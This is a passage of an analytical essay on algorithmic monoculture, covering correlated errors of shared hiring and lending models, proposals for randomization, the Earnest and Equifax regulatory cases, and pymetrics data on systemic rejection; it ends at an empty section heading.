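Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose their sources of advice in their own interest, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of the best achievable total. This holds for any number of firms and any number of shared or private rankings, but it requires each source to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A model of a biased manager can break that condition. If the manager reliably ranks people with a career gap below weaker candidates without one, the model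 will usually rank such pairs incorrectly. The guarantee weakens as such violations grow, and in extreme cases there is no limit on the loss.

### Do models with shared parts fail the same people?

Two employers can make the same mistakes without using the same model, for instance because their vendors trained different models on the same data. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured how often models fail the same people. They divided the proportion of people whom every model fails by the proportion expected if the models failed independently. If three models each fail 10% of people independently, all three will be expected to fail the same 0.1%. If they all fail the same 2% instead, the ratio is 20.

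In one set of experiments, researchers trained several models on records such as German credit contracts and US census data. Each model predicted something different about a person, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The researchers trained the models either on the same people's records or each on its own random sample of the same dataset. The error rates were almost identical, but the models trained on the same records were generally wrong about the same people more often.

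There were exceptions, and the gap closed as the samples grew. In the census data, the overlap was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss people whom every model fails. The experiment probably understates what happens when several firms train on one credit team's decisions, because both versions used data from a single source. A quirk in all the records would have affected both versions equally, so the comparison could not have revealed it.

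The results for shared models were mixed. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, which developers then adapt to particular tasks. Bommasani and colleagues expected models adapted from the same foundation model to fail the same people more often than models trained from scratch. The opposite happened when the task was to spot earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The researchers suspect that the models trained from scratch learned peculiarities of that photo collection, while the foundation model's much broader training kept the adapted models from doing so.

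With text, the systems' failures overlapped most when developers left the foundation model unchanged and added only a simple final step, as the researchers had expected. But a method that kept 99.92% of the model's internal settings produced about as much overlap as one that adjusted all of them. How much two systems share is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail the same person.

Toups and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial systems that recognise spoken commands, emotions in faces and the sentiment of a text, comparing three vendors for each task. On one set of recordings, the Microsoft, IBM and Google systems failed 22%, 26% and 47% of the time. If the failures had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. Shared failures were more common than expected by chance in all eleven datasets.

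These shared failures don't prove that the vendors used the same data or methods. Some cases are harder than others, and the systems were more likely to fail together on faces whose expressions people also disagreed about. But they also failed together on faces that people found easy to read. For difficulty alone to explain the results, about a quarter of the cases would need a failure rate around 3.5 times the overall rate. Toups and colleagues could not test whether shared components were responsible, because little is known about how the companies built their systems.

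### When does an arbitrary rule wrong someone?

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary hiring rule can be harmless when one employer uses it but wrong when a thousand do. They begin with a hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The rule is arbitrary because it serves the manager's own aims badly. But Creel and Hellman don't think it wrongs the people it excludes, because an employer has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently.

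There are exceptions. An employer may wrong applicants by ignoring the criteria in its own advertisement, and it does wrong them by rejecting them for their race. But the wrong in those cases is the broken commitment or the discrimination, and it would remain even if the rule were profitable.

Suppose many employers apply the shoelace rule because they bought the same software. Anyone with other laces is then shut out of much of the job market. Being shut out of work or credit restricts what people can do with their lives, and it can mark them as inferior to others. Creel and Hellman conclude that exclusion on this scale needs a justification under any of several moral theories, and the shoelace rule has none. A rule that does predict performance has at least some justification, but they think even that may not be enough if the exclusion is severe. On this view, the exclusion is wrong because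 it is so broad, and arbitrariness matters only because it removes a possible justification.

They therefore want to break up the pattern of exclusion rather than try to find every arbitrary rule, which would be very difficult. Preventing a single company from dominating the market would help, but not if its competitors trained their models on the same data. They mainly propose introducing randomness.

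Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, so employers can vary which one they use without losing accuracy. Suppose one of two equally accurate hiring models wrongly rejects Alice and the other wrongly rejects Juan. If ten employers all use the first model, all ten reject Alice. If each employer picks one of the two models at random for each decision, Alice and Juan each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being rejected by all ten. The expected number of mistakes is the same in both cases.

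Randomizing in this way is seriously limited when all the models copy the same judge. If a manager always marked people down for career gaps, any accurate model of their decisions will probably do the same. Choosing at random between ten such models would scatter the errors that arose by chance in training, but all ten would still share the manager's stable pattern noise. To scatter that too, employers would have to choose between models of different managers.

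*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) proposes a lottery in which people with stronger claims have better chances. Suppose ten employers share a ranking, and all ten reject a middling applicant who falls just below the cut-off. If each employer instead gave the applicant an independent 20% chance, the probability of being rejected by all ten would be about 11%. A weighted lottery reduces exclusion most reliably when many people are already rejected everywhere or when there are many decision-makers. The size of the benefit depends on how strong people's claims are, how closely the decisions are correlated and how many places there are. The drawback is that a weaker applicant will sometimes win a place over a stronger one.

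Averaging several models avoids that drawback. In a simulation in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), firms hired from a pool of 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of each person's value. They hired the best people when they all used the average of their separate estimates, slightly weaker people when each firm used its own, and the weakest when they all shared a single ordinary estimate. This fits Goldberg's finding that averaging 29 psychologists' ratings improved accuracy more than modelling one psychologist did. However, employers who share an average all get the same answer, so they all misjudge the same people. Averaging may also be impractical, since collecting every hiring manager's opinion on every candidate would defeat much of the purpose of automating the decision.

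### Does equal treatment require consistency?

Creel and Hellman defend lotteries against the objection that two people with identical files should get the same answer. They argue that people are alike or unalike only in relation to some purpose. If the purpose is to find good workers, a model that accepts nine good workers and rejects Alice, who is just as good, treats like cases differently even without a lottery. A consistent model gives the same answer to people with the same recorded facts, but people of equal merit may have different recorded facts.

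Hedden and Raghavan are not persuaded that fairness calls for a lottery. Equal chances may be fair when people have equal claims, but job candidates differ in merit, and perhaps the strongest candidate should get the job. They add that even if everyone ought to have some chance, a poorly designed lottery could be less fair than no lottery. If the fair chances for two candidates were 90% and 10%, always hiring the stronger one would be closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

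This argument is convincing when one candidate is clearly better. It is much less convincing when equally accurate models disagree about a candidate, as with Alice and Juan, because there is then no good reason to prefer the model that rejects Alice over the one that rejects Juan.

Hedden and Raghavan also challenge the idea that a shared algorithm shuts more people out. When the number of jobs is fixed, a shared flaw changes who is left out but not how many. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share a ranking. Being rejected by one firm doesn't mean being rejected by the rest either, because once the first firm has hired its top choice, the runner-up is at the top of the list for the next firm.

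This is a strong reply to the calculation with ten employers, which assumed that each employer would take anyone its judge didn't wrongly reject. That assumption suits a lender's automatic rejection rule better than a firm with one vacancy, though Hedden and Raghavan think lending is similar to hiring because lenders have only so much money to lend. The reply is weaker against the complaint that the same people lose out every year. Hedden and Raghavan expect any decent algorithm to respond to new qualifications and recent performance, so that its rankings change over time. But a penalty for an old career gap doesn't disappear when the applicant earns a new qualification, and it can keep someone just below the cut-off for years even if the algorithm considers many other things.

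They accept that the risk to whole groups depends on the algorithms. If every available algorithm ranks some group or other at the very bottom, sharing one guarantees that an entire group goes without jobs, while using several might not. If no algorithm does this, an entire group can go without jobs only when employers use several.

### Human judges share prejudices too

The figure of 1 in 10 billion rests on the assumption that ten human judges would err independently. Hedden and Raghavan consider this kind of assumption implausible. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with a foreign accent, and they often have much the same information about each applicant.

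Even a little shared prejudice makes it much more likely that ten separate employers will all reject the same applicant. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that all ten hold the prejudice because it is common in their culture. Otherwise each may hold it independently, with a probability that keeps each employer's overall chance at 1 in 10. All ten will then reject the applicant about 1 time in 20. A single judge deciding for all ten would do so 1 time in 10, which is only twice as often.

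In some fields, people's errors overlap more than models' errors do. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two models on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' successes and failures coincided more than the models' did. On the darkest skin, however, both models failed on the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than chance predicts, while on the lightest skin they did so slightly less often than chance predicts. The dermatologists' overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone.

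Employers' prejudices seem to vary more than the errors of a shared algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant who met prejudice at one firm had a reasonable chance of avoiding it at another. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that rejections across 108 large firms closely matched what independent decisions would produce, while rejections by one vendor's algorithms did not.

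A shared model adds little harm when it encodes a prejudice that nearly every judge already has, because applicants could not have escaped it by going elsewhere. It adds more when it encodes one judge's idiosyncratic error, because most other judges would have decided correctly.

### Is one flaw easier to correct than many?

Perhaps the best argument for a shared model is that correcting it once corrects it for everyone. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to detect when every outcome comes from a single ranking. When many firms use different algorithms, the outcome also depends on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first.

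In the example with a million restaurant owners, suppose an audit has a 90% chance of finding the flaw before the lender uses the model. The risk of a million wrongful refusals falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the expected number of errors falls from 10,000 to 1,000. To get the same reduction with human officers, the lender would have to find nine in ten of those with the flaw, and many of them might have decided too few such cases to show a pattern. It would then have to change each officer's habits, which is harder than editing a rule.

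This only works if someone looks for the flaw and has a reason to fix it. When several companies have similar but separate models, normal improvements may not reach the people who need them most. Toups and colleagues followed the commercial systems from 2020 to 2022. When one system improved, 27% of the errors it could have fixed were cases that both of its competitors also got wrong, but only about 10% of the errors it did fix were such cases. In one dataset, an improved Amazon system corrected 78 of these shared failures and created 78 new ones. No company can see all the others' decisions, so each may not know that its failures are shared, and none is responsible for the people whom every system fails.

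A shared flaw can also prevent the evidence against it from appearing. If only 1 in 100 loan officers turns restaurant owners away, the others approve many of them, and the owners who repay show that the refusals were mistaken. If every lender uses a model that rejects restaurant owners, none of them gets a loan, so there are no repayments to reveal the mistake.

Hedden and Raghavan think this failure to explore is perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They modelled a series of people who each choose between two options with unknown success rates and always take the one that has done better so far. An unlucky start can make everyone abandon the better option permanently. This happened more often when everyone shared one record of past results than when separate groups kept their own, because a second group might have better luck. Hiring is less vulnerable because two firms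 can't employ the same person, so some must try candidates further down the list. Separate judgments still did better in their simulations of hiring, unless the firms pooled their initial information.

Deliberately varying a few decisions can provide the missing evidence. Large online platforms already show some results they expect to be worse to learn from people's reactions, and Hedden and Raghavan note that even small amounts of randomness can be enough. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants its model would decline and compare their repayments with the model's predictions. If the restaurant owners in the sample repaid as reliably as everyone else, the lender would have reason to correct the model for all restaurant owners.

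## What does the record in lending show?

Lending is a good place to look for human errors built into models, because lenders record their decisions and whether the people they approve repay. The Earnest case is a detailed public account of how a lender turned staff decisions into models. Several large studies also compare loan officers with automated systems, and in two of them the automated systems did clearly better.

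### How staff choices became rules at Earnest

In July 2025 the student loan lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million and to change how it builds, tests and documents its lending models. In its press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office accused Earnest of training models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them because the two sides settled.

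Some of these decisions became fixed rules and others did not.

| What staff decided | How it became a rule | Whom it affected |
|---|---|---|
| A college's default rate should count | Staff gave it a weight on the scorecard, where it stayed until 13 September 2017 | Applicants refinancing student loans |
| Applicants need at least a green card | Earnest made this a knockout rule, which lasted until 30 June 2023 | Anyone without one, for all three of its loan products |
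| Some applicants deserve an exception | It didn't, because underwriters decided case by case | Whomever the underwriter singled out |
| Past refinancing decisions are worth repeating | Earnest allegedly designed a second model to replicate them | Applicants for new student loans, which it began offering in 2019 |

Giving the college default rate a weight was the decisive step, because the scorecard then counted it every time, whereas an underwriter reading files might take a college's repayment record seriously in one case and ignore it in the next. The rate may have had some value as a predictor. But the office alleges that Earnest had no firm procedure for finding out whether the variables its staff picked predicted default, and that this one penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Earnest's policy was that its compliance officer should receive written certification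 that each new lending criterion met the company's fair lending rules, but the office says the officer never received one.

Lawyers may disagree about what Earnest should have done differently. Metrey (2025), in *No AI Law?*, interprets the office as objecting to Earnest's failure to test the default rate, not to its use of public data. But the office also alleges that Earnest broke the law each time it used the rate in underwriting, and the settlement bans the rate from future models regardless of test results.

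The underwriters' overrides did not reliably correct a bad rule. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions to the model's recommendation. In practice, until 2018, underwriters could change both the decision and the price without that approval. They had no written policy on when to do so and no standard way of recording it. In internal messages, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments. Any one of these adjustments could move an application across the approval threshold. As a result, some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. The lack of records also makes it hard to tell which underwriter had which habit.

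If Earnest did design its second model to copy the refinancing decisions, one underwriter's isolated exception would have had little effect on the model. But the model would have repeated a discount that many underwriters gave to lawyers at top firms, provided that its inputs included the applicant's employer or something similar.

A variable can also keep affecting decisions after a lender removes it. For example, a scorecard might mark down graduates of one college for two years because of the college's default rate before the lender deletes that variable. A new model trained on those decisions can learn to mark down the same graduates based on the college's rank or name. The settlement reduces this risk by barring Earnest from using the default rate or school rank, and from building any model that replicates the green card rule.

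Rejected applicants would have had trouble spotting these rules. US law requires a lender to give specific reasons for turning someone down, and Earnest's employees chose the reasons from a drop-down menu. At times the menu lacked some of the educational variables in the models. When the true reason was missing, employees picked another, so an applicant rejected because of their college might have been given a different reason.

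### Why a wrongly rejected group stays rejected

The green card rule also kept Earnest from learning whether the people it excluded would have repaid. This is the selective labels problem, in which outcome data exist only for accepted cases.

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose predicted risk of default is below 10%. Each year, 2,000 restaurant owners and 2,000 nurses apply. The lender's model, built from the old credit team's judgment, is wrong about both groups.

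| | Restaurant owners | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate the model predicts | 20% | 5% |
| True default rate | 6% | 15% |
| Loans in the first year | 0 | 2,000 |
| Defaults the lender observes | No data | 300 |
| Predicted rate after retraining | 20% | 15% |

After a year the lender retrains the model on its results. The 300 defaults show the mistake about nurses, and the new model declines nurses. There are no results for restaurant owners, so a developer has to reuse the old figure or guess from other groups. If the lender keeps the old figure, each year it will turn away another 1,880 restaurant owners who would have repaid.

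Retraining on repayments therefore corrects excessive leniency much better than excessive harshness. A group that the model starts declining also drops out of the data. If the nurses' true default rate later fell to 6%, this lender would not find out. Its reported default rate would look excellent, because it counts only the people the lender approved.

A few approvals don't necessarily solve the problem. An officer might visit restaurants and approve only the 50 with full dining rooms, without recording why. Those 50 owners would probably repay unusually well. A model trained on their files, which list only income and debts, could make the opposite mistake and treat restaurant owners in general as safer than they are.

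A lender can fill the gap more easily if it approves some rejected applicants at random, but it can also learn from disagreements among its staff. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) uses such disagreements at a British lender that made small loans at interest rates averaging about 600%. The lender's branches used a blind rotation to assign each first-time applicant to a loan examiner, although immigrants generally saw an examiner of the same background. The study covers 45,507 applications and 254 examiners. Moving from the strictest examiner to the most lenient raised an applicant's chance of taking out a loan by 36 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 66%.

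The rotation gave strict and lenient examiners similar applicants, so the loans that only lenient examiners approved show how well some of the people rejected by strict examiners would have repaid. This evidence depends on disagreement among examiners. If the lender had replaced all 254 with a model of the strictest one, there would have been no lenient decisions to compare. The method also can't be used to estimate repayment by applicants whom every examiner would reject.

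### A bias that came from the bonus scheme

Dobbie and colleagues used the same disagreement between examiners to test for bias. They looked at borderline applicants, who would get a loan from a lenient examiner but not from a strict one. If examiners hold everyone to the same standard, borderline applicants from different groups should be about equally profitable. If one group's borderline applicants are more profitable, examiners have held that group to a higher standard.

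Borderline applicants born in Britain brought the lender £197 each in long-run profit, and borderline immigrants brought £570 more than that. Borderline younger applicants brought £340 each, and older ones brought £348 more than the younger ones. Profit did not differ significantly between borderline men and women. By the lender's own standard of profit, its examiners were turning away too many immigrants and older people.

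The likely cause was the examiners' pay. Their bonus rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. Immigrants and older applicants were more likely to default early than other applicants who were just as profitable in the long run. When Dobbie and colleagues repeated the test using early default instead of long-run profit, they found no significant bias. They consider prejudice a less likely explanation, partly because most immigrants saw an examiner of their own background.

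A model trained on the examiners' decisions at such a lender would probably have learned to be too strict with the same groups. Training it on early defaults would not have helped much, because the examiners were already trying to avoid those. Someone had to notice that the lender was measuring the wrong outcome before the bias could be removed.

Dobbie and colleagues trained an algorithm on long-run profit and compared it with the examiners. The second most lenient fifth of examiners rejected 8.5 percentage points more applicants than the most lenient fifth, and the extra rejections cost the lender £29 per applicant. If the algorithm had chosen the same number of extra rejections, the lender would have gained £38 per applicant, or £33 if the algorithm had not used nationality, age or gender. The examiners did much better on early defaults, which affected their bonus, than on long-run profit.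 Their extra rejections cut the default rate by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for an algorithm trained for that purpose.

The study estimates that the lender would have earned 21% more per applicant if the algorithm had made all the decisions. This figure is less certain than the comparison between examiners, because it holds only if the algorithm correctly predicts the profits from people who never borrowed. Higher profits for the lender also do not necessarily benefit borrowers, and Dobbie and colleagues say they cannot estimate whether people are better off with loans this expensive.

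### Underwriters against a machine

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) reports a more direct test at one of the ten largest US car lenders. In 2013 the company introduced an automated system alongside its human underwriters. The company randomly assigned each of about 2 million applications to one or the other with equal probability. About 140,000 of the applications became loans.

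The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%, and the machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, an improvement of about 10%. The machine's loans were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a reduction of 6.8%. This is strong evidence that automation made the loans more profitable, but some of the gain may have come from the machine's interest rate, which was about 0.44 percentage points higher, rather than from better judgment of risk. Only approved applicants have repayment records, so these results cannot show how many good applicants the underwriters and the machine each turned away.

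The underwriters consistently favoured risky loans just below a company limit. The company restricted risky loans worth more than 125% of the car's value and required a higher interest rate for them. Underwriters were competing with other lenders, and just below the limit they could offer a risky borrower a more attractive price. After three years, the machine's loans just below the limit had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters', and its lead in profit grew to 28%. A model trained to copy the underwriters could have learned to favour the same risky loans.

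The underwriters did worst on the difficult cases, which are the ones it seems natural to leave to people. In the 2025 journal version of the study, Jansen and colleagues report that people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters' results became much worse as loans became riskier and more complex, while the machine's stayed fairly stable.

### When loan officers add something

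Other experiments suggest that people can improve on a model if they have information it lacks. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. All 428 suppliers in the experiment received recommended credit limits from the same company, whose neural network predicted late payment. A randomly chosen half also received a slider for adjusting the recommendations to reflect their own expertise and private information.

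Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among the suppliers with the slider. The benefit came from customers that were private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little information. For public companies, and for private ones on social media, the suppliers with the slider did no better than the others. Where many suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider had worse results, perhaps because they accepted more risk to win sales.

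The experiment compared more human discretion with less, not people with a machine. Suppliers' actual lending differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average, and those without the slider could still depart from it. Costello and colleagues also caution that two months is a short period and that they did not register their choice of subgroups in advance. (Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board.)

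Suppliers with the slider adjusted the same customer's limit by very different amounts in the same month, with a standard deviation more than three times the average adjustment. Costello and colleagues take this as evidence that the suppliers weren't just reacting to public information, which would have moved them all in the same direction. But pattern noise, which comes from individual quirks in judgment, would produce a similar spread. The fall in late payment suggests that at least some of the adjustments reflected real knowledge, but a model trained on one supplier's adjustments would copy that supplier's quirks along with the knowledge.

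More recent work also finds that the value of human judgment depends on the circumstances. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that loan officers at a company lending to small businesses added more to an AI model's recommendations when they used soft information, such as impressions that are hard to record as numbers, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, a researcher at Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations.

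These studies are mostly evidence about automation in general. The models in the British and trade credit studies learned from repayment, not from loan officers' decisions. The car lender's results would look the same whether its system's rules came from repayment records or from a credit manager's beliefs. The best evidence that a model of a person's judgment can outperform that person is still the older research on linear models, only a small part of which involved loan officers.

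### The same scale without a judge

A model can repeat an error hundreds of thousands of times without having learned it from anyone. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, describes a fault at Equifax, which sells credit reports and scores to lenders, in its *Consent Order* (2025). On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on one of its servers. Some calculations that depended on the current date, such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, began using a fixed date instead. The scoring formulas used the results of these calculations and produced wrong scores.

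The fault lasted until 8 April. Equifax calculated that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. The regulator concluded that thousands may have been offered worse credit terms. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings. Its $15 million penalty also covers failures in how it handled disputes and identity theft, according to the regulator's case summary, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*.

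Equifax's error came from test code that its engineers had put on a live server, not from anyone's decision that these people were bad risks. That made it easier to recognise and measure. The company knew what the code was supposed to do, so it could compare the faulty scores with correct ones and count the people affected. Earnest had no correct scores to compare with its own. If its staff gave a college's default rate too much weight, the software still did what they intended, and only repayment data could reveal the mistake.

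### One team's quirk or everyone's bias?

To show that an error is idiosyncratic, an investigator needs to know what other competent judges would have done with the same applicants. The Massachusetts investigators did not make that comparison, because they were trying to establish whether Earnest had treated consumers unlawfully. If most lenders' credit teams would also have counted the college default rate, using it was a shared error. The discount for lawyers at top firms looks more like one team's preference, but even that may have been common among student lenders.

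A test for group bias can also miss a quirk. Suppose a lender approves 70% of White applicants and 63% of Black applicants, so the second rate is 90% of the first. Its new model wrongly declines every restaurant owner, and they made up 2% of the people previously approved in each group. The approval rates fall to 68.6% and 61.7%, and the second is still 90% of the first. The annual fair lending tests that Earnest must now run could detect a rule that disadvantages one racial group more than another, but not a rule like this. The settlement also requires Earnest to keep each application's inputs, prediction and decision, along with the repayment history of any loan. Those records would be more useful for finding such a rule, although they wouldn't show whether the rejected restaurant owners would have repaid.

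Conversely, finding a group bias doesn't show that one person's quirk caused it. The British examiners shared a bonus scheme, and the US car underwriters faced the same limit and the same competition for loans. Their errors were systematic but common to many people doing the same job.

The British data come closest to separating individual examiners from the group, and they contain little sign of strong personal patterns. Examiners differed greatly in overall leniency, but each was similarly lenient toward immigrants and non-immigrants, older and younger people, and men and women. Dobbie and colleagues think the differences came more from appetite for risk than from different readings of the same information. This is evidence against large quirks involving nationality, age or gender, but not against narrower ones. The typical examiner handled only 179 first-time applications at a branch.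 A quirk about an occupation shared by 2% of applicants would have affected three or four of them, too few to distinguish it from chance. If a model learned that quirk and decided a million applications, it would affect 20,000 people.

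## What does the record in hiring show?

Someone looking for work usually applies for several jobs, whereas most people want one loan at a time. Many employers buy their screening software from the same few companies, so the same model may screen an applicant for several employers and make the same mistake each time. Such mistakes are also harder to prove in hiring than in lending, because an employer never sees the work of the people it turned away, and even those it hires leave no record as clear as a missed loan payment.

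In the 2010s, Amazon built a résumé-screening tool trained on ten years of applications, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", for instance in the name of a sports team, and Amazon abandoned it. The tool had picked up a pattern common to much of the industry, so the case is weak evidence about the quirks of individual managers.

Much fuller evidence comes from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the agreement, pymetrics could ask for confidential company information to be removed but could not veto the findings.

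### Fifty employees as the standard

Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short games that measured traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. Each employer's judgment influenced the model mainly through its choice of at least 50 current employees in the role as examples of success. pymetrics trained the model to tell those employees' game results apart from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5.

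Whoever picked the 50 employees, along with the managers who had hired them, in effect decided what counts as a good applicant, though nobody in this process marks applicants as good or bad. If a sales manager likes bold people, hires them and then nominates them as examples, the model will select for risk-taking, even if cautious people sell just as well.

A group of 50 is also small enough for chance to mislead the model. Suppose half of all people play a certain game quickly, and speed has nothing to do with the job. A random group of 50 employees has a 10% chance of including at least 30 fast players. With 20 irrelevant traits like this, about two will seem typical of good employees by chance, and the model can then favour applicants who have them every time it assesses someone for the position.

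The models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants on average. Employers used the recommendations in different ways, and the data do not show whom they hired. But a position attracted an average of 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read them all, so Bommasani and colleagues count applicants the models did not recommend as rejected.

### One session, many applications

An applicant could play the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused the stored results whenever the person applied for another position in that period. Someone who played with a bad headache in early March would be assessed on that result until late January. This resembles occasion noise, except that the applicant's performance varies rather than the judge's.

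Reusing results, like sharing a judge, bunches rejections together without changing how many an applicant can expect. Suppose an applicant has a 60% chance of a recommendation from each of five employers on a normal day and no chance on a bad day, that one day in ten is bad, and that the employers' decisions are otherwise independent. If the applicant plays the games on a different day for each employer, the chance of five rejections is about 2%. If one session counts for all five, the chance is about 11%, because a bad day then leads to rejection by every employer. The expected number of recommendations is 2.7 in both cases.

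Bommasani and colleagues did not measure how much a person's results vary between sessions, so the real effect could be smaller or larger. An employer could reduce the effect by letting people play again, which would give them the second chance many applicants get when they interview badly at one company and then try another.

### How many people does every model reject?

Systemic rejection means that one applicant is turned down everywhere they apply. Some people will have this experience even if employers decide independently, so the study needed a baseline to compare with the observed rate. For people who each applied to k positions, the observed rate is

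observed rate = people rejected for all k positions / all people who applied to k positions

The baseline uses each position's selection rate, s, which is the proportion of its applicants that the model recommends. For one applicant, the probability of k independent rejections is

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

The baseline rate is the average of this probability over all the applicants. If Ana applies to three employers, her probability is how often all three would give a rejection if each judged a different, randomly chosen applicant in her place.

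Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same three employers, which recommend 60%, 50% and 50% of them. If the decisions are independent, 10% of the applicants (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5) should be rejected by all three. The last column of the table shows how the results might look if the employers' models tend to agree.

| Recommendations | People, if decisions are independent | People, if models tend to agree |
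|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 180 |
| One | 350 | 270 |
| Two | 400 | 320 |
| Three | 150 | 230 |

Both columns contain 1,600 recommendations, and each employer recommends the same number of people in both. But agreement leaves 80 more people with no recommendations and gives 80 more people a recommendation from every employer.

In the pymetrics data, the share of applicants who received no recommendation was above the baseline for every number of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with about 3% if each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of its applicants. The study's own baseline is more exact because it uses each position's rejection rate. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received none.

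The 4% figure for ten positions represents only about 21 people, because just 522 applicants applied to exactly ten. The results for two, three and four applications are based on much larger groups, of about 368,000, 102,000 and 36,000 people. More than 84% of applicants applied only once, so they could not be rejected repeatedly.

Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that more than one company used, and 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one model. A person who applied to both employers in a pair using the results of one session got the same score from both. Few people did this, so it explains little of the excess. Most of the excess must come from models that employers commissioned separately but that gave similar weight to the same stored results.

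### Would applying more widely help?

Because an algorithm can score a person for a job they never applied for, the researchers could test what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They drew 1,000 applicants at random, and pymetrics ran their stored results through 495 models, which produced usable results for 939 applicants. Even the least successful of these got recommendations from 52 models.

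So the models did not exclude anyone completely. Different jobs call for different traits, and the employers' choices of example employees evidently differed enough to give everyone some chance. The effect was much weaker than the total exclusion a single shared model can cause.

But nobody can apply for every job, and some of those 52 models may have been for positions on another continent or in a profession the person knew nothing about. Bommasani and colleagues also simulated a more realistic search. For each position a person had actually applied to, they added every other position that shared at least one applicant with it. This expanded the average person's options from 1.23 models to 145. They then drew models at random from these options. A person had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions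 had been independent.

Even then, a recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter, so someone who wants an interview would have to apply to more than 25.

### Fake résumés and real people

Bommasani and colleagues checked whether human recruiters also reject the same people more often than chance predicts. They used an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between October 2019 and April 2021. Each company screened the applications in its own way, and the economists recorded whether it contacted the applicant.

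Kline and his colleagues generally had not sent the same résumé to more than one company. Bommasani's team therefore treated applications as coming from the same person if they matched on name, race, gender, age group and several other details, such as membership of a political club. Home addresses could differ, because the experimenters had chosen addresses near each job. The table gives some of the results.

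| Applications | Fictitious applicants | Expected with no callback | Observed with no callback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 16 | 405 | 1.2% | 1.5% |

The observed figures are sometimes above the baseline and sometimes below it, but taken together they do not differ significantly from it. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of systemic rejection in the pymetrics data may be specific to centralised algorithmic screening.

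The comparison is less conclusive than it looks because the fictitious applicants were meant to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ. Some people are poorly suited to most of the jobs they apply for, and independent recruiters would repeatedly reject them for good reasons. Suppose half of all applicants have a 20% chance of rejection each time and the other half a 64% chance, for an average of 42%. Without sharing any software, independent recruiters would reject about 8.5% of people four times out of four, close to the 10% in the pymetrics data. But they would reject only about 0.6% ten times out of ten, well short of the observed 4%, so differences in suitability would have to be more extreme to account for all the repeated rejections.

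People who find work also tend to stop applying, so those who apply to ten positions may include unusually many who do badly everywhere. The simulation avoids this problem because it scored every sampled person on models they had not chosen, and rejections still overlapped. The overlap could still be due to some people really being less suitable.

The two datasets differ in other ways. The 108 companies contacted about a quarter of the applicants, while pymetrics recommended more than half. The companies' jobs were all entry-level and in the United States, while pymetrics screened people around the world for positions up to director. Some of the companies may also have used algorithms, probably from different vendors. A cleaner test would compare human recruiters with pymetrics on the same applicants, but no such data exist.

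The study had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance at work, so it shows that rejections were correlated but not that they were mistaken. It also cannot link the rejections to any one manager. One manager's odd choice of 50 employees would affect only a single position, or the few that shared its model. The overlap between employers more likely comes from the games, stored results and model-building method that pymetrics supplied to all of them.

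### How a good average hides bad positions

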